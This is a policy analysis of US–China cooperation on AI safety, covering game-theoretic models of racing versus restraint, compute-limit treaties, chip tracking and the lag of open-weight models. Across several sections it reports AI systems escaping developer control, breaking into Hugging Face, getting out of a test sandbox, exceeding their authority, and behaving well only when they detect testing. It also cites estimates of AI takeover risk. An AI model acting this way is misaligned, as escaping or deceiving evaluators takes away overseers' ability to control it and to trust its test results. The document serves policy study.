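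Under Sheehan's rule, a safety method can be worth sharing even if it is not entirely separable from the rivalry. In the payoff formula, the safety gain belongs mostly in v, because Americans benefit from fewer Chinese accidents whatever the state of relations. The harm from making a rival's models more capable depends on how intense the rivalry is, so it belongs in c. The rule amounts to sharing when v is much larger than any loss in c.

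The two percentages are hard to determine, however, because they depend on what is counted. Suppose a model carries out each step of a task correctly 98% of the time, and a new method raises this by 2%, to 99.96%. On a 50-step task that fails if any step is wrong, the model's chance of success rises from about 36% to 98%. The model is therefore 2% more capable when scored on single steps, but more than twice as capable when scored on finished tasks. The safety figure has a similar problem. A model that complies with 3 dangerous requests in 100 instead of 4 is 25% safer by that count, but a determined criminal can repeat a refused request, so the actual reduction in risk may be smaller.

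It is also unclear who would measure how much a safety method improves capability. American researchers can test the method on American models, but the relevant effect is on Chinese ones. Chinese developers could measure that, but they would have a reason to understate any gain so that the sharing continued. Joint testing would avoid relying on either side's word, but it might require one side to have access to the other's models, which Bucknall and colleagues say creates more opportunities for harm.

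Even an honest evaluator would probably measure capability better than safety. Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found so much awareness of being tested in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not reliably show whether the model really acts as its developers intend. A method could therefore appear to make a model 25% safer when it had only taught the model to behave well in tests.

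Some capability gains also appear too late to be included in an early assessment. A review of the induction-heads paper's effects in March 2022 would have missed the faster language model it contributed to, which Poli and colleagues published the following year. A government that has shared an insight cannot take it back once it proves useful for something else.

Sheehan offers his figures as an illustration, and they work best for methods that are far from the line. Officials could start with a simpler question, whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want the method. Such a developer would want a better way of training on human feedback or a demanding test of hacking skill, but not a filter that removes weapons research from training data, because the filter only takes an ability away. Bengio and colleagues list shared filters of this kind among their research priorities.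 Even these would need careful handling, since a weapon-maker could use a detailed list of what to remove to learn what to look for.

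## Loss of control: a shared danger whose remedy is restraint

An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm both countries, whichever of them had built it. A model that is good at hacking is at least useful to the government that has it, but no government benefits from a system that no longer follows instructions.

AI systems have already escaped their developers' control on a small scale. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. The next month Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing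 it.

The remedy is harder to agree on than the danger. The nuclear powers could end fallout by testing underground and still improve their warheads. A developer who does not know how to control a more capable system has no similar way to avoid the danger while still advancing. The surest precaution is to delay training the system or to train a smaller one, and either means making less use of the chips that Washington is withholding from China. In the payoff formula, the shared danger makes *v* large for both sides, but the remedy makes *c* large too.

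### When restraint pays

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Each country either restrains its AI training or races. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0, but there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from each country's payoff. If both race, each gets 50, and the chance of the catastrophe is *q*, which is higher than *p* because both are taking risks.

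A country that races alone therefore gets 100 − 1,000*p*, and if both race, each gets 50 − 1,000*q*. A country that restrains itself while the other races gets −1,000*p*, because it shares the danger but not the gains.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the other restrains | If the other races | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 4% | Restrain 50, race 80 | Restrain −20, race 10 | Racing, always |
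| *p* = 8%, *q* = 12% | Restrain 50, race 20 | Restrain −80, race −70 | Restraint, but only if the other restrains |
| *p* = 8%, *q* = 14% | Restrain 50, race 20 | Restrain −80, race −90 | Restraint, always |

With a *p* of 2% and a *q* of 4%, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 10, although both would get 50 if they restrained. When *p* is 8% and *q* is 12%, a country need only think the other is more than 25% likely to restrain for restraint to be its better choice. If *q* rises to 14%, restraint is better for each country even if the other races.

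If its rival holds back, a country does better to hold back too when *p* is above 5%. If its rival races, the country does better to hold back only when *q* exceeds *p* by more than 5 percentage points, meaning that its own racing would add that much to the danger. A government could therefore believe the risk was enormous and still race. If it put *p* at 30% and *q* at 33%, holding back while its rival raced would be worth −300, and joining the race would be worth −280.

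The choice also depends on the state of the rivalry. If relations improved, so that racing alone was worth 60 and being left behind was worth 40, both thresholds would fall from 5 points to 1. At a *p* of 2% and a *q* of 4%, restraint would then always be the better choice, whereas before racing always was. Because a government cannot base this decision on the danger alone, cooperation on safety cannot be separated from the contest over the technology.

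Nobody can measure *p* or *q*, so each government has to act on its own estimates. If Washington estimated them at 2% and 4%, it would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing might estimate them at 8% and 12%, but it would still race if it saw Washington racing. By either government's estimates, both would have done better if both had held back. The same is true in every row of the table, so the two governments always share an interest in an agreement that both would keep. Whether they would keep it without enforcement depends on their estimates.

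### What the two governments appear to believe

In its first AI safety framework, published in September 2024, China's internet regulator could not rule out that a future system might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later it added that such a system's intelligence might suddenly leap. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Beijing has since warned of a "self-accelerating" trend in AI.

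President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". One of three main themes at a forum held during the conference was how to manage emergencies caused by AI agents that escape control (Wang and Gao, *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, 2026). Xi called for human control again in Shenzhen that November (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

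Chinese experts now discuss the danger in terms Americans would recognise. MacCarthy writes that the World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI safety, released shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments. He takes it as a sign that Beijing is ready to discuss keeping AI under full human control. Common terms would help negotiators, even though the report is not government policy.

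Hu Naying is a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary on AI systems that overstep their limits, Hu said recent incidents did not show that AI was generally out of control, but warned that safeguards were falling behind what models can do. In the academy's tests, some leading models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions.

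None of this commits China to train smaller models. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Some worry more about American AI that works as intended than about AI that escapes human control. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI down a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reports.

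President Trump has acknowledged the danger but has not accepted restraint as the remedy. In January 2025 he spoke of AI as "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner read as awareness that people could lose control of it. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not let it happen. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave room for American rules.

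His administration's behaviour at home fits the second version better. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks that covers control of models as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration already in effect requires developers to get approval before they release advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Washington is therefore willing to restrain its own companies to some extent, but not under an international rule.

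Some researchers outside government put the danger far higher. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He warned of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). The host, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). A week later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This was his own judgement as a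 private citizen, and no experiment can confirm such a figure.

In the game, a *q* of 10% would not determine what either government should do. If *p* was 8%, each should restrain itself only if it expected the other to do the same. An outside observer also cannot tell what the two governments believe from the fact that they are racing, because a government will race if it thinks the danger is small, or if it thinks the danger is serious but expects its rival to keep racing.

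### Remedies from light to heavy

The least demanding remedy is for each side to improve its own safeguards. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Super Intelligence Force has given leading American developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each government can make such rules without the other's consent and without showing it anything. But a country that fears falling behind will be reluctant to adopt rules strict enough to slow its developers much.

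A slightly heavier remedy is to agree on warning signs. The Chinese regulator's frameworks already list two that also worry Americans: a system copying itself and a system acquiring outside resources. The two governments could report such events through the incident channel. Hu also suggests joint testing and sharing experience of incidents. Such warnings might also make heavier remedies possible, because convincing evidence could lead a sceptical government to raise its estimates of *p* and *q*.

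The evidence may not be convincing, though, because models can behave differently when they are being tested. Christiano also raised this problem in Toronto, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). A government may also suspect its rival of exaggerating a danger to slow it down, as the Global Times suspected Anthropic of doing.

Under a conditional pause, the two governments would agree in advance which warning signs should stop training, and both would stop if one appeared. Such a deal suits governments that disagree about the risk. An official who thinks the signs will never appear gives up little by agreeing, while a worried official gets a pause when it is most needed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty of roughly this type. It would use the amount of computing power used in training as an "initial filter"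 to find models that need close scrutiny, and auditors could halt those they judged too dangerous.

A conditional pause has two weaknesses. A country whose own model shows the sign that would trigger the pause has a motive to hide it, especially if that model is the best in the world. The sign may also come too late. Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months, which would leave governments little time to work out how to stop. He would rather developers slow down immediately, by "not training GPT-7", until they have built the means to slow down later.

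### Limits on training compute

The most restrictive remedy is a fixed limit on training. Developers can estimate a training run's size by counting its computational operations, so a treaty can set the limit as a number. *Taking control* (2023) proposed banning runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, regulating those between a lower danger threshold and that limit, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. In 2024, Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, 38 times the proposed limit.

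The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would require monitoring of training runs that reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model with the same processing speed as the H200, would take about a week to perform that many. MIRI chose this level so that hobbyists training small, permitted models would not cross it by accident.

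The draft also covers models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Developers often give a finished model further training to improve its reasoning or teach it new tasks, and MIRI would ban any such post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations. MIRI reasons that no treaty could stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public, but it could still stop large modifications to them. MIRI would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers train more capable models within the limits.

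MIRI's proposal is the clearest case for premise 1, since it restrains chips, models and know-how. It would also reach much further into the contested technology than American export controls do. The American rule on rented chips applies to data centres that supply Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H200s. MIRI's threshold is sixteen H100s, about a fiftieth of that capacity, so inspectors would have to know about sites far too small for the American rule to cover, even if the chips themselves could help with the counting.

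The right threshold is also open to dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether to count only the computing power used in a model's initial training or also what developers and users spend on it afterwards. Some drafters propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At each review, the United States and China would have to negotiate again over computing power, which they are competing for.

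### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that threats could restrain countries as a treaty would. It argues that if a country's rival is about to build a vastly more powerful AI, the country's survival is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system. The country will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, for example with a cyberattack. Each side expects this and holds back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

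Deterrence has one advantage over a treaty in that it can restrain officials who do not believe in loss of control. If sabotage would reduce the gain from racing alone from 100 to 40, a country whose rival is holding back should hold back too, whatever the value of *p*, because it gets 50 by doing so.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, because each side's threats slow the other down. But it argues that deterrence probably couldn't stop progress for good, and warns that it could lead to war. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and the paper predicts that this would be dangerously unstable.

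MAIM would also make safety part of the rivalry. Each government would need to know how close the other was to building a dangerous system, and would have to learn much of this by spying. Either might mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Governments would also be less willing to use the incident channel, because reporting that they had lost control of a powerful model could prompt a strike on the data centre that trained it.

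### The objection that the leader gives up more

The game treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. Suppose the United States would get 80 and China 20 if both raced, while a limit would give each 50. Washington would then prefer the limit only if *q* was above 3%. American officials who think the danger is lower than that have good reason to believe a training limit would help China at America's expense. Terms that kept the present ratio of computing power would meet much of this objection, though Beijing might then refuse to accept staying in second place.

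The leader is also freer to slow down, because it can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken. Christiano thinks weak security is putting that chance to pause at risk. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a rival steals the methods and American developers later need to slow down, the rival can race ahead. Gibbs reports his fear that Washington will conclude AI is too dangerous to continue only after an adversary has the technology.

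He therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take at least several months and possibly a year. He admits few people share this view. Others could reply that the companies should fix their security while continuing to improve their models. Either way, the companies can improve security without an agreement with Beijing, and doing so would protect the American lead and make a later pause safer.

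### The objection that private restraint may be enough

A handful of companies train the most capable models, so they might be able to stop training them without a treaty. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access. A voluntary pause avoids the hardest part of the diplomacy, since nobody has to inspect Chinese data centres or discuss export controls.

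The companies have strong reasons not to pause for long. Christiano himself said that the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" was driving a race to the bottom among developers. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The day before, Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement, which has more than 1,000 signatories, about the company's risk-taking. Investors who have paid for rapid growth are unlikely to welcome a long halt.

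Chinese developers would also have to join the pause eventually. Otherwise, a pause by American companies would delay the most dangerous systems only until Chinese companies caught up. Thorbecke argues that both countries should slow the race and set up direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information. Private talks could begin before the governments agreed on anything, but Chinese companies could hardly promise a long pause if Beijing wanted them to catch up.

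## Checking limits on AI through the chips themselves

A promise by companies or governments to limit AI training is of little use unless each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Most proposals for checking rely on chips, which inspectors can count more easily than model weights or know-how. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and developers need thousands of them.

The number of chips inspectors can safely lose track of depends on the limit they are enforcing. An Nvidia H200 running at 40% of its top speed, a realistic rate for training, performs about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which the short-lived American control on weights applied, would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for that long. A run of 10<sup>24</sup>, the ceiling that *Taking control* proposed, would need only about 290. If inspectors missed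 1% of a million chips, those 10,000 chips could finish the smaller run in three days but would need almost ten months for the larger one. The same inventory could therefore be accurate enough to enforce the higher limit but not the lower one.

### Registering the chips

Inspectors would start with a register of chips. The manufacturer would give each chip a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. This needs no new technology, but someone would have to track chips through resales and shell companies, which nobody does reliably now.

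Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over diverted chips, shows how hard it can be to trace chips once they are sold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers, and then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. When senators asked Jensen Huang on 3 December how many chips Megaspeed had received, he gave no clear answer.

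A register would make such resales visible in future. It would also have to cover the millions of chips already sold, but for those it would depend on owners' declarations, so a government that wanted a secret reserve could leave some chips undeclared from the start.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A register lists where each chip should be. To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

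No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the message has to go out and come back, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. A reply from the island of Hainan, in China's far south, would take at least 13 milliseconds because it is about 2,000 km away. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

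A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a landmark server but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. The server has to be close to the chip's approved site, and several servers can narrow the area further. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not always from one in Singapore.

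The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip. A cheap device could then answer from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Extraction is difficult, but a government would have more resources for it than a smuggler.

Location checks are the most advanced of the new methods. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that engineers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

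On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

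### Accounting for what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a chip is still cannot tell who is renting it or what they are computing. To check a limit on training, they would also need an account of how each large data centre used its computing time. A site with 20,000 H200s can perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month at 40% of top speed. If its operator could show that nearly all of those operations went to permitted work, little capacity would be left for a secret training run.

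To back up its account of how it trained a model, a developer could save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would pick an interval at random and repeat that stretch of training. If they got nearly the same weights, the developer had described the work honestly. They would have to allow for small differences, because different chips round numbers differently. They would also need access to the developer's weights and data, which no company would willingly give a rival.

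A chip's built-in software could count operations, record how much data the chip exchanged with neighbouring chips, and sign the record. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, whereas answering users' questions takes much smaller groups. Inspectors might therefore recognise a large training run from these records without seeing the model.

Sensors could also go on the network cables and power supply, inside a sealed box that would show any tampering. The box would work with older chips and Chinese ones because it would not depend on the chip's design. But a developer might be able to disguise the traffic, and engineers have much less experience with these methods than with location checks.

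Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the boxes were intact and the chips matched the register. They could check a sample. If 5% of a large site's chips were missing or false, testing 60 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. Sampling cannot find undeclared data centres. For those, governments would rely on satellite images, electricity records and informants, which work better for large sites than for small ones.

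| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who holds the declared chips | Undeclared chips | Simple, but no worldwide register exists |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | The user and the purpose | Demonstrated; Nvidia is extending its use |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer described it honestly | Runs on undeclared chips | Research on small models |
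| On-chip or sealed monitoring | Signs of a large training run | Disguised work and undeclared sites | Research and prototypes |
| Site inspection | Whether chips match the register | Undeclared sites | Ready wherever governments allow access |

### The Chip Security Act

Washington wants location checks for a different reason, to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require that a way to verify an advanced chip's location be in place before the chip is exported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from that July, would accept audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or signals to a landmark server. Exporters would have to report diversion or tampering, according to the summary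 in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

The Commerce Department's deadline has varied between drafts. Legis1 reports 180 days from enactment, while an August 2025 House amendment allows a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down or collecting data on its use, would wait for a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

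The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. By July the bill was due to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), but it was still not law in early December.

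The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who is co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the requirements being seen as feasible, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. But the company's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account more believable.

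Some of the bill's supporters are mainly concerned with AI safety. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for it on behalf of a movement that fears AI catastrophe, yet its *The Chip Security Act* argues that tracking will keep American AI "dominant globally". That argument may win votes in Congress, but it makes it harder to persuade Beijing that chip tracking serves a shared interest.

The two uses also conflict in practice, because a complete register of China's chips would include the smuggled ones. The two governments could agree on an amnesty for chips already in China, or have an international body hold the register and publish only totals. Congress would probably resist an amnesty. Mollman reports that Tim Scott, the committee chairman at Huang's hearing, said "that door must be slammed shut" if advanced chips were reaching China.

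### The alleged backdoor in the H20

Beijing has already objected to American tracking technology. On 31 July 2025, eleven weeks after the Chip Security Act appeared in the House, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and told it to submit documents. The regulator said in its public notice that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

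Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer published a longer denial, arguing that a deliberate weakness in a chip would help hackers. The Chip Security Act does not require a remote shutdown. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Act states that it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

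Beijing still has some reason for suspicion. Before the House bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose a law requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before each one could connect. Even if one law banned kill switches, Congress could require them in a later one. Nvidia also writes the updates for its chips' built-in software, so a Chinese buyer cannot rule out a chip gaining new functions later.

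The regulator may also have had a commercial motive, since Chinese officials were urging companies to buy from Huawei. Outsiders cannot tell how sincere its alarm was. But a location check that an American company designs and an American agency enforces would give Beijing the same grounds for complaint, even if the check's stated purpose were AI safety.

### Chips made in China

American law cannot make Huawei build location checks into its chips, so the more China relies on Huawei, the smaller the share of its computing power such checks can cover. Suppose China has computing power equivalent to a million H200s, with 800,000 from American companies and 200,000 from Huawei. If export controls and Beijing's buying policy cut the American part to 200,000 while Huawei's part grows to 500,000, China's total falls to 700,000, but the amount outside American tracking more than doubles.

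The Center for AI Safety Action Fund proposes a way around this. It argues that without location checks, the Commerce Department must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and freer exports, which allow smuggling. With the checks, the department could approve more sales. That may work in Malaysia or Brazil, but it is less promising in China, where the government has discouraged companies from buying even the American chips they are allowed to have.

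International inspectors could instead count chips as they left Chinese factories, as they would at TSMC. But the inspectors would learn how many working chips each factory produced, and Washington could use those figures to decide which equipment to restrict next, so Beijing would want firm limits on who saw them.

Export controls may also make it harder for outsiders to track China's chip production. Chinese chipmakers have long relied on ASML's lithography machines, and sales and service records help outsiders estimate how many chips the factories could make. The MATCH Act would ban the export of all ASML's "deep ultraviolet immersion" machines to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A ban would slow Chinese production, which would make a large secret training run harder. But if Chinese companies eventually replaced the machines with their own, foreigners would know much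 less about the factories' capacity.

### Whether verification is impossible

Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime" and argue that the secrecy of commercial models rules it out. Their point about secrecy applies to a treaty on what models can do. Under a limit on computing power, inspectors would not need to examine the models, as long as the chip counts and monitoring records were accurate. The harder problem is that each side would suspect the other of rigging the equipment.

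Weapons inspectors have worked on that problem for decades, and some of their methods would suit chips:

- Each side installs its own sensors, and both sets of readings have to agree.
- The inspectors bring several identical devices. The host picks one to install and takes another apart to look for hidden functions.
- A sealed device compares the secret data with the declaration and reports only whether they match.
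- The two sides repeat part of a training run on a computer that both have examined, under joint guard, and erase it afterwards.

These methods don't require either government to trust the other's chips. A government that rigged a chip to falsify its log would also have to fool the sensors on the chip's cables and power supply. There could still be a hidden flaw that only one side knows about, and the methods don't help find undeclared sites. If inspectors get access, "almost impossible" is too strong a description of verifying a training run that needs 29,000 chips, though it is closer to the truth for one that needs 290.

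The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar suspicions over a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. The US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The two countries resolved this through the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of rivals cooperating on verification. American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site with their own instruments, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The treaty came into force in 1990.

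American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial on a small cluster of older chips, without either government first agreeing to a limit or changing its export rules. They would need to start well before a limit was urgent, since the nuclear treaty took effect sixteen years after it was signed.

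## Chinese open-weight models and what export controls still do for safety

Some AI safety researchers support export controls because they think powerful AI is less dangerous when fewer people control it. Their reasoning has little to do with beating China, since they think keeping chips scarce protects everyone, including the Chinese. If they are right, relaxing the controls to improve relations with Beijing would remove a safeguard. But the Chinese companies that the controls are meant to slow now publish models that anyone can download.

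### The claim that export controls are a safety measure

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the claim against the writer Zilan Qian, who thinks that describing the controls this way makes it harder to work with Chinese researchers on safety. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes more dangerous as more people can use the most capable systems.
2. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build such systems.
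3. Export controls keep enough of those chips from China to stop or delay its developers.
4. The controls therefore keep dangerous systems in fewer hands and give American developers more time.
5. American developers use that time to make AI safer.

The essay accepts that export controls reduce the risk but criticises Americans who expect Chinese colleagues to support them for that reason. People may agree that only a few should control powerful AI but disagree about who. A Chinese official could believe that the controls make a catastrophe less likely and still oppose them because they deny China the chips.

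It also suggests a compromise in which Washington would stop selling chips to Chinese companies but let them rent computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. The November 2026 rule on rented chips instead restricted such rentals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A lead makes AI safer only if American developers use some of it to work on safety.

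Open weights are a problem for the fourth step of the argument, which assumes that whoever builds a model decides who can use it. A single company with enough chips can make a dangerous system available to anyone by publishing its weights. Export controls could then cut the number of Chinese developers from ten to one without reducing the number of people who can use a Chinese model.

### How far behind the open models are

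Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 was at 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a higher-scoring open model.

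Most other estimates are longer. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines models' results on many tests into one score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a similar index of general ability and another of hacking skill, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

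| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | The best ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
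| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on those tests may overstate how capable open models are.

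These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Those models matter to an American developer deciding how long it can pause, and they probably make its real lead longer than the table suggests. A bank worried about hackers would care more about how soon criminals can download models with the abilities of today's closed ones. UK AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so this preparation time shrank while the export controls were in force.

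### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the finished Kimi K3 model much further, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became better at breaking into software as this training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. The company removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

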